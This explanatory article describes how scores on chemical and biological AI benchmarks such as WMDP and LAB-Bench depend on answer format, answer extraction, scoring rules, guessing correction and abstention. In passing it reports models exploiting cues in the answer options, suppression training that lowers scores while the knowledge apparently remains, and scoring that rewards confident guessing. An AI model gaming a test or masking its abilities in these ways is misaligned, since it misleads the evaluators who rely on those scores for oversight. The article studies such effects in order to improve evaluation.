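# Answer formats and scoring rules in chemical and biological benchmarks for AI models

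## How a laboratory question becomes a benchmark score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators give to different models to compare them. Chemical and biological benchmarks test language models on laboratory science tasks, such as recalling a fact, finding the fault in a failed experiment or planning a procedure. Each question, together with its reference answer or grading criteria, is called an item. The published result is usually a single percentage. It depends on what the model knows, on the answer format (the form in which the model must respond) and on the scoring rule, which turns responses into points and points into a score.

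### Why developers and governments run these tests

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* warns that a model that reasons well about biological data might also help someone with minimal expertise recreate a biological threat, although access to laboratories and materials remains a barrier. Testing for dangerous capabilities is now part of companies' safety policies, their voluntary commitments to the White House and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). Developers publish the results in model reports, also called system cards or model cards.

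Governments also run tests through their AI safety and security institutes, and have begun to shape the methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 2026 on draft practices from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework that relates its safety practices to the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

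A percentage alone does not show whether a model's ability is worrying, so evaluators often compare it with a human baseline, the score of a described group of people on the same or a similar test. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the company's model, Beam, scored 48.5% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, a set of 200 items on routine laboratory knowledge. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reports that even 33% exceeds the median score of expert biologists. The comparison is loose, because each expert answered only items from their own field while Beam answered all 200. For another biology test in the same report, the human figure is a mean instead of a median. Scores are also not directly comparable when experts write free answers and the model picks from a list. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends that people work with the same instructions,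 response format and tools as the model.

A score can also be compared with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer has promised to act. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development. The AI Lab Watch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the High threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model reaches if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.

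That definition contains no percentage, so somebody has to argue from the score to the threshold. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern. Ruling out is generally easier. If a model fails questions about prerequisites after a serious attempt to get its best performance, it probably cannot guide a novice through the whole task, but passing them does not show that it can. Reflection makes the same reservation about its chemistry test. It rates Beam's chemical risk as "Limited" relative to comparable open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

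### From item to score

An invented benchmark item can illustrate the process. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a chosen stretch of DNA, and the copies appear as a band on a stained gel.

*A student runs a routine PCR on a plasmid sample. Beside it she runs a positive control, with DNA that gave a strong band last week under the same conditions. On the gel the size ladder is clearly visible, but neither the sample nor the control shows a band. What is the most likely explanation?*

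- A. The DNA in the sample has degraded.
- B. Both reactions lacked a shared reagent, such as the polymerase.
- C. The gel stain did not work.
- D. The sample does not contain the target sequence.

The answer is B. The visible ladder argues against a failed stain, and the failed control points away from the sample.

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) treat a benchmark as a series of steps (dataset, prompt, response generation, extraction and scoring, aggregation) and the score as the result of all of them. They audited only cybersecurity benchmarks, but the mechanical faults they found may well occur in chemistry and biology benchmarks too.

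The evaluator wraps the item in a prompt with instructions, including how to mark the final answer. In several of Reflection's biology tests, the instructions contained a placeholder that began with a dollar sign. Some models copied the sign into their answers, and the software treated these clear answers as missing until Reflection began removing the sign before reading them.

The model generates its response under fixed settings, including a length limit. In one benchmark that Berriche and colleagues audited, the limit was five tokens (fragments of words), below the minimum accepted by the service hosting GPT-5.4. Every request failed, and the model scored 0.3% only because stray letters in the error messages were marked as correct answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

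**Extraction.** Software must now find the chosen letter in the text. The procedure in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) first searches for patterns such as "the answer is" followed by a letter, then has a small language model read the response, and gives priority to the small model's result. Pattern matching alone can fail much more often for some models than for others. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports extraction failures in 3.6% of responses from the largest Gemma-3 model tested and 32.4% of those from a small Llama-3 model.

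Evaluators can also skip the text and take the option letter to which the model gives the highest probability. This label-probability scoring can change scores substantially in either direction. On one cybersecurity benchmark, Berriche and colleagues found that it raised Gemma-4's score from 45.7% to 86.6% and lowered Qwen3.6's from 85.9% to 59.2%.

**Grading.** Grading a multiple-choice answer such as option B means comparing its letter with the correct one. For a written answer, a person or a language model (a "model grader") must decide whether the response is correct. Even for multiple choice, the grading method can change which model scores higher. In *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), Gemma-3-27B beats Qwen-3-32B on the general-knowledge test MMLU when answers are graded by matching text patterns, but loses when people or a language model grade them.

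Some responses contain no usable answer. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts them as wrong because it treats following instructions as part of what the test measures. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves them out of the calculation. The choice makes little difference when few responses are unreadable, as in that paper's validation sample, where 1.3% were. But in a case from Berriche and colleagues, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct, so its score was 0.2% if missing answers counted as wrong and 100% if they were left out.

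Refusals, in which a model declines to answer on safety grounds, raise the same problem. Three of the biology tests in the *Beam Model Technical Report* count a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that refuses can get the same score as one that lacks the knowledge to answer.

**Averaging.** Models often give different answers to the same question, so Reflection ran each automated biology benchmark three times and pooled the attempts. The 200 molecular biology items therefore produced 600 attempts, each with equal weight. The alternative is to count an item as solved if any attempt succeeds. In one task, the model designs DNA fragments for later assembly, with ten targets and three attempts at each. Beam passed 23 of 28 completed attempts, or 82.1%, but it solved every target at least once, so the alternative method would give 100%. Reflection excluded two attempts that ran out of time;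 counting them as failures would have lowered the average to 76.7%. The average measures how reliable the model is, while the best of three is closer to what a persistent user could obtain if they could check the results.

Repeating the same items gives a steadier estimate of the AI model's performance on them, but does not measure how well it would do on other questions of the same kind. NIST has proposed a statistical model that estimates this broader performance, along with the difficulty of each item.

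### One item in four formats

The PCR item above is single-answer multiple choice, with four options and one correct answer. A model that knows nothing about PCR can guess and be right a quarter of the time. If it knows only that a visible ladder means the stain worked, it can eliminate C and guess among the other three. It can also recognise the answer from the wording, because B is the only option about both reactions and, in the question, neither reaction worked.

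*BenchMarker* (2026) distinguishes two uses of such cues. A model can pick the odd one out, which bypasses the question, or it can infer the question from the options, which is less of a problem because the model then answers roughly what the test setter intended. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much the options reveal about the answer by training a small model to pick the correct one without seeing the question. The model reached 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where guessing gives 10%. The result shows that the cues exist, but not that a model uses them when it is also given the question. Without this training, the same small model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro.

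In a multiple-response version, the model must select every correct statement from a list:

1. The fault probably lies in something that both reactions shared.
2. The visible ladder makes a staining failure unlikely.
3. The result shows that the sample lacks the target sequence.
4. A reagent mix prepared without polymerase would give this result.
5. Running the same gel for longer would probably reveal the missing bands.

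Statements 1, 2 and 4 are correct. The model can still recognise a true statement that it could not have produced, and it can compare the statements, since accepting 1 gives a reason to doubt 3. Guessing helps much less if only the complete set earns credit. The format can also hide what a model knows. In a cybersecurity benchmark whose instructions and questions sometimes conflicted, Berriche and colleagues found that models gave a single letter on 10% to 33% of the items that required several, and so received no credit for them.

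The open-ended short-answer version keeps the description of the experiment but removes the options, so a model cannot eliminate wrong answers or recognise the right one. The reference answer might be "A reagent or condition common to both reactions failed, for example missing polymerase." A model can still give the stock explanation for any failed PCR, which happens to be right here, write something vague ("a problem with the reagents"), or name six causes so that the grader might accept one. Chandak and colleagues mention vague and multiple answers as possible ways to get past a model grader, but did not test them.

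Degraded primers, the short pieces of DNA that start the copying, would also explain the result if both reactions drew on the same stock. Without the answer options, the reference answer must now state whether "bad primers" counts as correct. This problem is common in questions converted from multiple choice. Chandak and colleagues kept only the questions that were specific enough without their options and had a unique answer, which eliminated more than half.

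For the long version, the model explains the result and plans the next steps, and a grader scores the answer with a rubric, a list of criteria that often carry different weights. The rubric here might give three points for inferring a shared fault from the failed control, two for using the ladder to rule out the stain, two for proposing to repeat both reactions with fresh reagents and one for proposing to check the cycler. A model could earn the points for the last two criteria, 37.5% of the total, by listing generic troubleshooting steps without interpreting the gel.

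### Chance level and its correction

The chance level is the score expected from random guessing under a given format and scoring rule. For single-answer items with *n* options, it is 1/*n*. The scoring rule matters as much as the format. On the five PCR statements, tossing a coin for each gives an expected score of about 3% if all five judgments must be correct to earn credit, but 50% if each correct judgment earns a fifth of a point. For open-ended answers, the chance level is usually close to zero.

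Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the items and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected score is then *k* + (1 − *k*) × chance. Solving for *k* gives the usual correction:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives Beam a score of 62.4% on 408 four-option chemistry questions. Correcting for guessing yields (0.624 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.499, or about 50%. The same correction can be made by counting questions. Beam got roughly 255 right and 153 wrong. Blind guessing produces three wrong answers for every right one, so 153 wrong answers imply about 51 lucky guesses. Subtracting these from 255 leaves 204, half of the 408 questions. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, 2023), a review of 21 scoring methods for human examinations, traces this version of the formula, right − wrong / (*n* − 1), where *n*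 is the number of options, to 1924.

The correction assumes that an examinee either knows an answer or guesses blindly, so it does not show that Beam "knows" half the answers. Kanzow reports that critics have attacked this assumption for about a century, because most people have partial knowledge. A model that can always eliminate two of four options, and then guesses, scores 50% on average. The correction turns this into 33%, although the model cannot narrow any question to one answer. A model with a firm misconception can score below chance and get a negative corrected score.

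The formula reliably sets the expected score from guessing to zero, which helps when one test has four options per question and another has ten. It does not change the ranking of models on the same test if all of them answer every item. It also widens the margin of error. If the 408 questions were a random sample of possible questions, the margin would be about 4.7 percentage points either way for Beam's score and about 6.3 for the corrected score.

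### What a changed score can mean

When a score rises from 50% to 60% between two model reports, readers can conclude that the newer model is better only if the items, prompt, settings, answer extraction, grading and averaging all stayed the same, and the difference is larger than chance would explain.

The test may have changed instead. New items, a new prompt or the removal of the options all require the model to answer again under different conditions. Chandak and colleagues had models write answers to questions from GPQA Diamond, a selected part of GPQA. They used only questions that people could answer without options. Scores dropped by more than 20% across models. The models had the same scientific knowledge as before, but writing an answer was harder than choosing one.

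Scores can also differ when the answers are the same but the scoring rule changes. A model that selects statements 1 and 2 in the PCR item but misses 4 gets zero under exact-match scoring, which requires the complete set, and 80% with partial credit for each correctly judged statement. Berriche and colleagues call this re-scoring, as opposed to re-generation, in which the model produces new responses. Re-scoring isolates the effect of the rule, but it is possible only if someone has kept the original responses. When a developer releases a new model, revises the items and changes the scoring at the same time, readers cannot tell from the two published percentages alone how much of the difference is due to the model.

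## Four-option questions: the WMDP benchmark

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark is a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, each with four options and one correct answer. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it when most tests for dangerous capabilities covered only a few scenarios and were private, so outside researchers could not use them. Its purpose was to measure hazardous knowledge in language models and to test methods of "unlearning", which try to remove such knowledge from a trained model and leave the rest intact. Researchers still use it for unlearning, for example in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), and Beam's chemistry score comes from it.

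### A proxy for dangerous knowledge

A public test cannot include the knowledge it is meant to detect, so Li and colleagues collected questions about precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge. For example, if cloning a gene into a plasmid were the secret, a question about how enzymes cut DNA would test a component, and a question about a different cloning method would test a neighbour.

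Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. For biology and chemistry, two further experts judged whether a question revealed anything sensitive. The whole set cost more than $200,000 to develop. The preprint had 4,157 questions, and the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668. The current set contains about 1,270 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions.

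The biology part covers topics such as virology, genetic engineering and the history of biological weapons. Of the 412 chemistry questions in the preprint, the largest group (130) is labelled "general knowledge", followed by synthesis with 78, while purification has 20. A model's overall chemistry score does not show which of these groups it did well in.

Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that the knowledge is missing but, as with other tests of prerequisites, a high score does not show that a model is dangerous. They also checked the proxy by testing two models, each before and after unlearning, on 122 biology questions they had removed from the benchmark as too sensitive to publish. The models' accuracy was similar on the private and public questions. This is useful evidence that the public questions can stand in for more sensitive questions of the same kind. It is weaker evidence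 about misuse, because the private questions came from the same project and had the same format, so whatever helps a model pick the right option in one set probably helps in the other.

### Taking the most probable letter

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Label-probability scoring uses these numbers directly. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the input consists of a short description of the task, the question, the four options labelled A to D and the cue "Answer:". The evaluator looks up the probability of each letter as the next token and takes the highest:

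ŷ = argmax over ℓ in {A, B, C, D} of log *p*(ℓ | *x*)

Here *x* is the input, *p*(ℓ | *x*) is the probability the model gives to letter ℓ after reading *x*, and ŷ is the letter that counts as the model's answer. "Argmax" means the letter with the largest value, and taking the logarithm does not change which letter that is. The score is the share of questions on which ŷ matches the answer key.

In the earlier PCR item, where B is correct, a model might give B a probability of 0.30, D 0.15, A 0.10 and C 0.05. The remaining 0.40 goes to other tokens, perhaps to the "I" of "I cannot help with that". The evaluator compares only the four letters, so the model gets the same point as one that gives B a probability of 0.97.

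This method avoids several problems with written answers. There is no text to search for a letter, so extraction cannot fail. The model cannot refuse or abstain, because some letter always has the highest probability. Repeated runs are unnecessary, since the method involves no random sampling. However, the model cannot reason in writing before it answers and must favour the right letter immediately after the cue.

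Reflection scored 13 models on the 408 chemistry questions in this way. The results ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%, or from about 45% to 71% after the correction for guessing. GLM-5.3 came first, followed by GLM-5.2 with 77.5% and Kimi K3 with 77%. First and third place are about five questions apart, which is too small a gap to support a ranking. Beam scored 62.4%, about 64 questions behind GLM-5.3, and that gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

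Reflection describes Beam's WMDP-related capabilities as limited. This is fair in comparison with other open-weight models, provided that the method treats them all alike. But Reflection built Beam for coding, reasoning and agentic work, and this test doesn't let it reason. The percentages could mean that Beam knows less chemistry than GLM-5.3, or that it depends more on working out an answer. As Reflection points out, they also don't measure Beam's safeguards, because the method doesn't let a model decline to answer.

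### Reading a written letter

The other way to score the same question is to let the model write a response and then read the letter from it. The *WMDP* implementation in Inspect Evals, the UK government's open-source collection of evaluations, does this. Its prompt instructs the model to respond only with "ANSWER:" and a letter, and the software calculates the share of correct letters. This leaves no room for an explanation in the response, although many recent models reason in a separate stage before they respond. An evaluator can also ask the model to explain its reasoning first and give the letter at the end.

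Reflection scored written answers on its biology tests. It set every model to its highest reasoning effort and allowed up to 65,536 tokens per call. The models could therefore reason at length in writing on these tests, while the chemistry scores in the same report come from models that could not reason in writing at all.

On the PCR item, a model might initially give the highest probability to D, the option that the sample lacks the target sequence. If it can write out its reasoning before answering, it may take into account that the control also failed and change to B. Label-probability scoring would mark this model wrong, and written scoring would mark it right. The reverse is true for a model that gives the correct option the highest probability but refuses to write the answer.

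For this reason, the two kinds of figures should not appear in the same column of a table, even when the 408 questions are the same. In the audit of cybersecurity benchmarks described earlier, changing to label probabilities shifted two models' scores by more than 25 points, in opposite directions. The scores in Reflection's chemistry comparison span less than 20 points, so a new model added with a written-answer score could move from the bottom of that list to the top, or the reverse, without any difference in knowledge. The effect differs from model to model, so there is no fixed conversion between the two kinds of figures. For the same reason, using one method for every model, as Reflection did, makes a comparison much better but does not guarantee that the method affects every model equally.

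Reflection's chemistry and biology results differ in more than method. Beam scored 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a set of 100 questions on laboratory work with pathogens, and ranked first among the 13 models. Its chemistry score was similar, at 62.4%, but far behind the leaders. The two percentages are not comparable, because the pathogen test requires a model to select every correct statement from a list, and blind guessing gains almost nothing. Beam's better rank in biology is also not good evidence that its chemistry is weak. To separate knowledge from method, an evaluator would have to run the same 408 questions with both methods on the same models.

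### Questions that models answer without reading them

Neither scoring method prevents a model from using clues in the options. This matters for *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether a model stays ignorant of a dangerous subject if developers remove the relevant texts from its training data. If a filtered model still scores well above 25%, either the filter missed some of those texts or the model is using clues in the options to choose answers.

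Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, where random guessing would score about 25%. A reader who saw only the 46% would take it as a sign of considerable knowledge, even though the rule requires no biology.

O'Brien and colleagues then gave three much larger models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B chose the correct option 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. They included Llama 3.3 because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before WMDP came out in March 2024, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

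All three models answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly (31.81%). Three models guessing at random would all be correct on about 20 questions. Three models with the accuracies above would all be correct on about 179 if their successes were unrelated, so the models must have been finding many of their clues in the same questions. O'Brien and colleagues classified these 405 as shortcut questions and kept the other 868 as a "robust" subset.

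The robust subset still contains some clues, because a question stays in it if even one of the three models fails to answer it from the options alone. Based on the published percentages, Llama 3.3 got about 696 questions right from the options alone. Subtracting the 405 shortcut questions leaves about 291 of 868, or 33.5%. The same calculation gives about 29% for Llama 4 Scout and 27% for OLMo 2. These figures are much closer to chance, partly because all three models had answered every removed question correctly.

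They also made a version in which the model never sees the options. The evaluator puts each of the four answers after the question in turn and calculates how probable the model finds its wording. A long answer has a disadvantage here, because every additional token multiplies the total by a number below one. Two tokens with a probability of 0.2 each give 0.04, while five tokens with 0.5 each give about 0.03, although the model found every token of the longer answer more likely. The evaluator therefore averages the log-probabilities over the length of the answer:

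ŷ = argmax over *j* of (1 / *T*ⱼ) × Σₜ log *p*(token *t* of answer *j* | question, earlier tokens of answer *j*)

*T*ⱼ is the number of tokens in answer *j*. Researchers call this a cloze test, after exercises in which pupils fill a gap in a text. Random choice still gives 25%, since the evaluator compares four answers, but the model can no longer compare the options itself. Some questions make no sense in this form, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers. OpenAI's model o3 identified 197 such questions, and removing them left 1,076.

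### What filtering appeared to achieve

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on unfiltered data and others on filtered data. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. The weak filter did the same in that stage, but in a shorter final stage it used a small classifier to check the documents that the list had caught and restored many of them.

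The table combines scores from *Deep Ignorance* with the filtered models' cloze scores, which come from *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, EleutherAI's page for the released models. It also includes two widely used open-weight models from the same study for comparison. Chance is 25% in every column.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions | 1,076 cloze questions |
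|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% | 36.34% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% | 24.44% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% | 26.77% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.04% | 79.51% | 52.42% | 36.15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43% | 89.14% | 64.63% | 46.28% |

(The row for the strong filter does not quite add up. Its two subset scores imply 39.3% overall, and EleutherAI gives 35.37% for the robust questions. The differences amount to a few questions and change nothing below.)

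A reader who saw only the first column would conclude that filtering removes slightly less than half of the model's advantage over guessing, since the unfiltered model scores 27.8 points above chance and the strongly filtered one 14.9. The reader might also conclude that the strong filter is slightly better than the weak one.

All the scores are lower on the robust questions, but both filtered models still keep about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance. The order of the two filters reverses by less than a percentage point, so neither order deserves much weight. Most of the weak filter's apparent disadvantage in the full set came from the shortcut questions.

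On the cloze version, however, both filtered models score within the margin of error of blind guessing (roughly 2.6 points either way), while the unfiltered model scores 36.34%. On this evidence, filtering removed practically everything the test can detect.

The cloze test removes an opportunity to exploit the answer options, but it is also harder. Even the unfiltered model scores only 11 points above chance on it, so a small amount of remaining knowledge would be hard to detect. A model that cannot favour the right wording on its own might still recognise the right answer among four, and this recognition may matter when assessing whether a model could confirm a user's guess. The safest conclusion is that filtering removed a large part of the knowledge, and that the 34% to 35% on the robust questions reflects both remaining knowledge and test-taking skill, in unknown proportions.

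Some of the 405 shortcut questions also test knowledge of biology. The strong filter, which removed biology texts from the training data, lowered the model's score on these questions by 24 points, more than in any other column. It should have made little difference if models answered purely from clues such as length. The larger models used to identify these questions may sometimes have chosen correctly because only one option was a true statement about biology. Removing all 405 questions makes the test cleaner but also discards valid material.

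Lack of practice with multiple-choice questions explains very little of the gap between the unfiltered and the weakly filtered model. The filters could have lowered scores by removing biology exams along with dangerous texts, which would have left the models unfamiliar with the format. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained both models on 98,764 additional multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the robust questions, and the gap stayed at almost ten.

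The format also affects comparisons between models. Gemma-3 4B beats the unfiltered model by eight points on the full set, but the two are level on the cloze questions. The cloze questions are a different selection, so the format may not account for all of the change. Still, a reader who saw only the full-set scores would have been confident about a difference that does not appear on a reasonable alternative test.

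The type of question can even change which safeguard looks best. Circuit breaking is additional training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. According to EleutherAI, the unfiltered model with circuit breaking scored 29.49% on the robust questions, clearly lower than the strongly filtered model's 35.37%. On the cloze questions, the filtered model scored lower, at 24.44% compared with 29.09%. A variant of circuit breaking with extra adversarial training did well on both, scoring 27.42% on the robust questions and 24.44% on the cloze questions.

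Those low scores do not show that the knowledge is gone. In *Deep Ignorance*, further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid the effect of circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models. That text is unlikely to have taught the biology, so the circuit-broken model had presumably kept it. A low WMDP score is reasonable evidence of missing knowledge in an unaltered model, but much weaker evidence in one trained to suppress the subject.

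Scores can also rise for reasons other than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology papers with deliberate errors, then trained their filtered models on the results to reduce their knowledge further, but scores often rose instead. They suspect that the false texts made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the tests. They did not confirm this, but the models are unlikely to have learned correct facts from text designed to be wrong.

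### Why evaluators keep using four options

*Deep Ignorance* relies on four-option questions, despite their drawbacks, because its models are base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as assistants. EleutherAI warns that they do not follow instructions and often fall into repetition. Asking them for a reasoned answer would mainly test whether they can hold a conversation. Label probabilities avoid this problem because a base model still assigns a probability to each answer letter.

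The test is also easy to run. Scoring the chemistry questions takes 408 short computations per model and no grader, so a developer can repeat the test at many points during training. The cloze version needs four computations per question, which is still little compared with tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for a single written answer. Writing the questions was the expensive part, and Li and colleagues have already done it.

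Grading is objective in that an answer key settles every item. Two evaluators using the same model, prompt and software should get almost the same score, and Reflection fixed the version of the question set so that every model received identical items. The choice of method still requires judgment. Evaluators must decide between letters and full answers, and between all the questions and a subset. For Llama 3.1 8B, those decisions change the biology score from 72% to 46%.

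The fixed questions that make the test repeatable have been public since March 2024, and every model in Reflection's chemistry comparison is more recent. Some models may therefore have seen the questions and answers in training while others have not. Removing shortcut questions does not solve this problem, and a model that has memorised the answers will look knowledgeable under either scoring method.

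The format is most convincing for comparing models that share their design and training and differ mainly in the data removed, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Clues in the options help all of these models, though not always equally, and a second version of the test can show how much the clues matter. The format is less convincing as a measure of what a modern reasoning model could contribute to misuse. Such a model can write and explain an answer, so the main practical reason for reading only its letter probabilities no longer applies. Reflection's test also has no counterpart to the robust subset, because *Deep Ignorance* examined only the biology questions. It is therefore unknown how many of the 408 chemistry questions a model could answer from the options alone.

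## Questions that allow the model to decline: LAB-Bench and BixBench

Scoring WMDP by letter probabilities gives a model no way to abstain, meaning to indicate that it cannot determine the answer. The Language Agent Biology Benchmark (LAB-Bench), which the research organisation FutureHouse introduced in 2024, lets a model abstain by choosing the option "insufficient information".

LAB-Bench covers practical research tasks in eight categories, including reading papers and figures, looking up databases, troubleshooting protocols, manipulating DNA and protein sequences, and planning molecular cloning. All the questions are multiple choice, which *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes as a concession that made grading easier. Another concession was to paste DNA sequences into the prompt instead of having models fetch them from files or databases.

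### Accuracy, precision and coverage

Suppose the PCR item had a fifth option, E, for insufficient information. Choosing E would earn nothing, because the right answer is still B. But a model that chooses E has done less damage than one that chooses D and sends the student off to look for a fault in her sample. A plain percentage of right answers hides this difference, so LAB-Bench results come with three measures:

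- accuracy = right answers / all questions
- precision = right answers / questions answered
- coverage = questions answered / all questions

A question counts as answered if the model chose anything other than the abstention option. Accuracy therefore equals precision × coverage. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions, 60 of them correctly, has a coverage of 80%, a precision of 75% and an accuracy of 60%.

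*EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), a paper on literature search for AI systems, reports all three measures for several LAB-Bench categories. The table shows the results for DbQA, which tests looking up facts in biological databases. The two GPT models answered without retrieved evidence.

| DbQA | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.4% | 50.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4o | 46.7% | 42.8% | 20.0% |
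| GPT-5.4 | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.5% |
| Human experts | 86.6% | 86.3% | 74.8% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest accuracy, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, because it abstained on three quarters of the questions. It gave wrong answers to only about one in eight of all questions. GPT-4o had higher accuracy but lower precision, so the order of these two models depends on the measure.

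GPT-5.4 has practically the same precision as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three times the accuracy. If Claude answered the questions it was most confident about, GPT-5.4 had the same precision on a set almost three times as large, which presumably included harder questions, so it is not merely more willing to answer. Precision figures with very different coverage are based on different sets of questions, which readers can see only from the coverage figures.

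(The equation holds within a category but not for averages across categories, because an average of products is not the product of the averages. GPT-4o's average precision and coverage over four categories multiply to 34.4%, while its average accuracy is 35.2%.)

### A gain that came mostly from answering more often

*EMBL AI Librarian* describes a system that takes a question in ordinary language, searches Europe PMC (a large database of life-science literature), and returns relevant passages. On LAB-Bench, the system helped most in SeqQA, the category on manipulating biological sequences, where it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 52.5% to 63.8%. The model's coverage rose from 85.0% to 98.8%, but its precision rose only from 61.8% to 64.6%.

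If precision had stayed at 61.8%, the additional coverage alone would have raised accuracy by 0.618 × 13.8 = 8.5 points. The remaining 2.8 points come from the higher precision, now applied to almost all the questions. So about three quarters of the gain of 11.3 points came from answering more often. (Using the new precision for the calculation instead gives 8.9 points, so the split is not exact, but the conclusion is the same.)

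A model that answers more questions is not necessarily guessing more. Blind guessing among four options on the additional 13.8% of questions would have gained GPT-5.4 only about 3.5 points. If its earlier answers all stayed the same, it must have been right on about 82% of the additional questions. *EMBL AI Librarian* attributes the gain to the search supplying evidence that the model had previously abstained for lack of. The figures are also consistent with a model that could already have answered many of these questions and became more willing to do so once it had some text to read. Giving the model irrelevant passages and checking whether coverage still rises could help distinguish the two explanations.

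It is also unclear whether both runs used the same questions. According to the paper, the baseline figures come from the full benchmark and the figures with search come from the public part, about 80% of it. But the percentages for another category, Cloning Scenarios, fit 33 questions in both conditions, so the sets may have been the same. Those percentages correspond to GPT-5.4 answering 30 questions and getting 14 right without search, and answering 32 and getting 15 right with it. The published gain of 3.1 points in that category is therefore one more correct answer.

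For GPT-4o, search had the opposite effect on DbQA. Coverage fell from 46.7% to 32.9%, and precision rose from 42.8% to 53.8%. Accuracy fell slightly, from 20.0% to 17.7%, but the share of questions it answered incorrectly fell more, from 26.7% to 15.2%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### What a wrong answer should cost

Plain accuracy gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states the general result that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of scoring, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper examined, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, give no credit for "I don't know".

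Suppose two models can each answer the same 50 of 100 four-option questions. One declines the rest and scores 50%. The other guesses, gets 12 or 13 more right, and scores about 62.5%. Its extra points come only from guessing, and it gives 37 or 38 wrong answers with the same assurance as its right ones. A developer who trains or selects models by accuracy will prefer the guessing model.

The remedy in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* is an old one from human examinations: one point for a right answer, none for an abstention, and a deduction of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong one, where *t* is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

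*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Abstaining earns zero, so answering pays when this is positive. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, and since −*pt* appears on both sides, what remains is *p* > *t*. A model should answer exactly when its confidence exceeds the threshold. With *t* = 0.5 a wrong answer costs one point, with 0.75 it costs three, and with 0.9 it costs nine. (The paper lists a penalty of two for 0.75, apparently a slip, since by its own formula two belongs to a threshold of two thirds.)

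The 1924 formula from the first section, right − wrong/(*n* − 1), is the special case *t* = 1/*n*. With four options, a wrong answer loses a third of a point. This does little to encourage abstention, because a model that can eliminate just one option still raises its expected score by guessing. Some examiners have been much stricter. A 1930 rule in Kanzow's review, for questions with two options, gives 0.7 points for an omitted answer and deducts a full point for a wrong one, so answering has a higher expected score than omitting only above 85% confidence.

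The penalty for wrong answers can change how a system is judged. On SeqQA, GPT-5.4 answered 32.5% of the questions incorrectly without search and 35.0% with it. The table shows the scores for both conditions under several penalties, in points per 100 questions.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 52.5 | 63.8 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 41.7 | 52.1 |
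| 1 | 50% | 20.0 | 28.8 |
| 3 | 75% | −45.0 | −41.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −240.0 | −251.2 |

Search added 11.3 right answers and 2.5 wrong answers per 100 questions. It is therefore an improvement unless the harm from one wrong answer outweighs the benefit of about 4.5 right ones.

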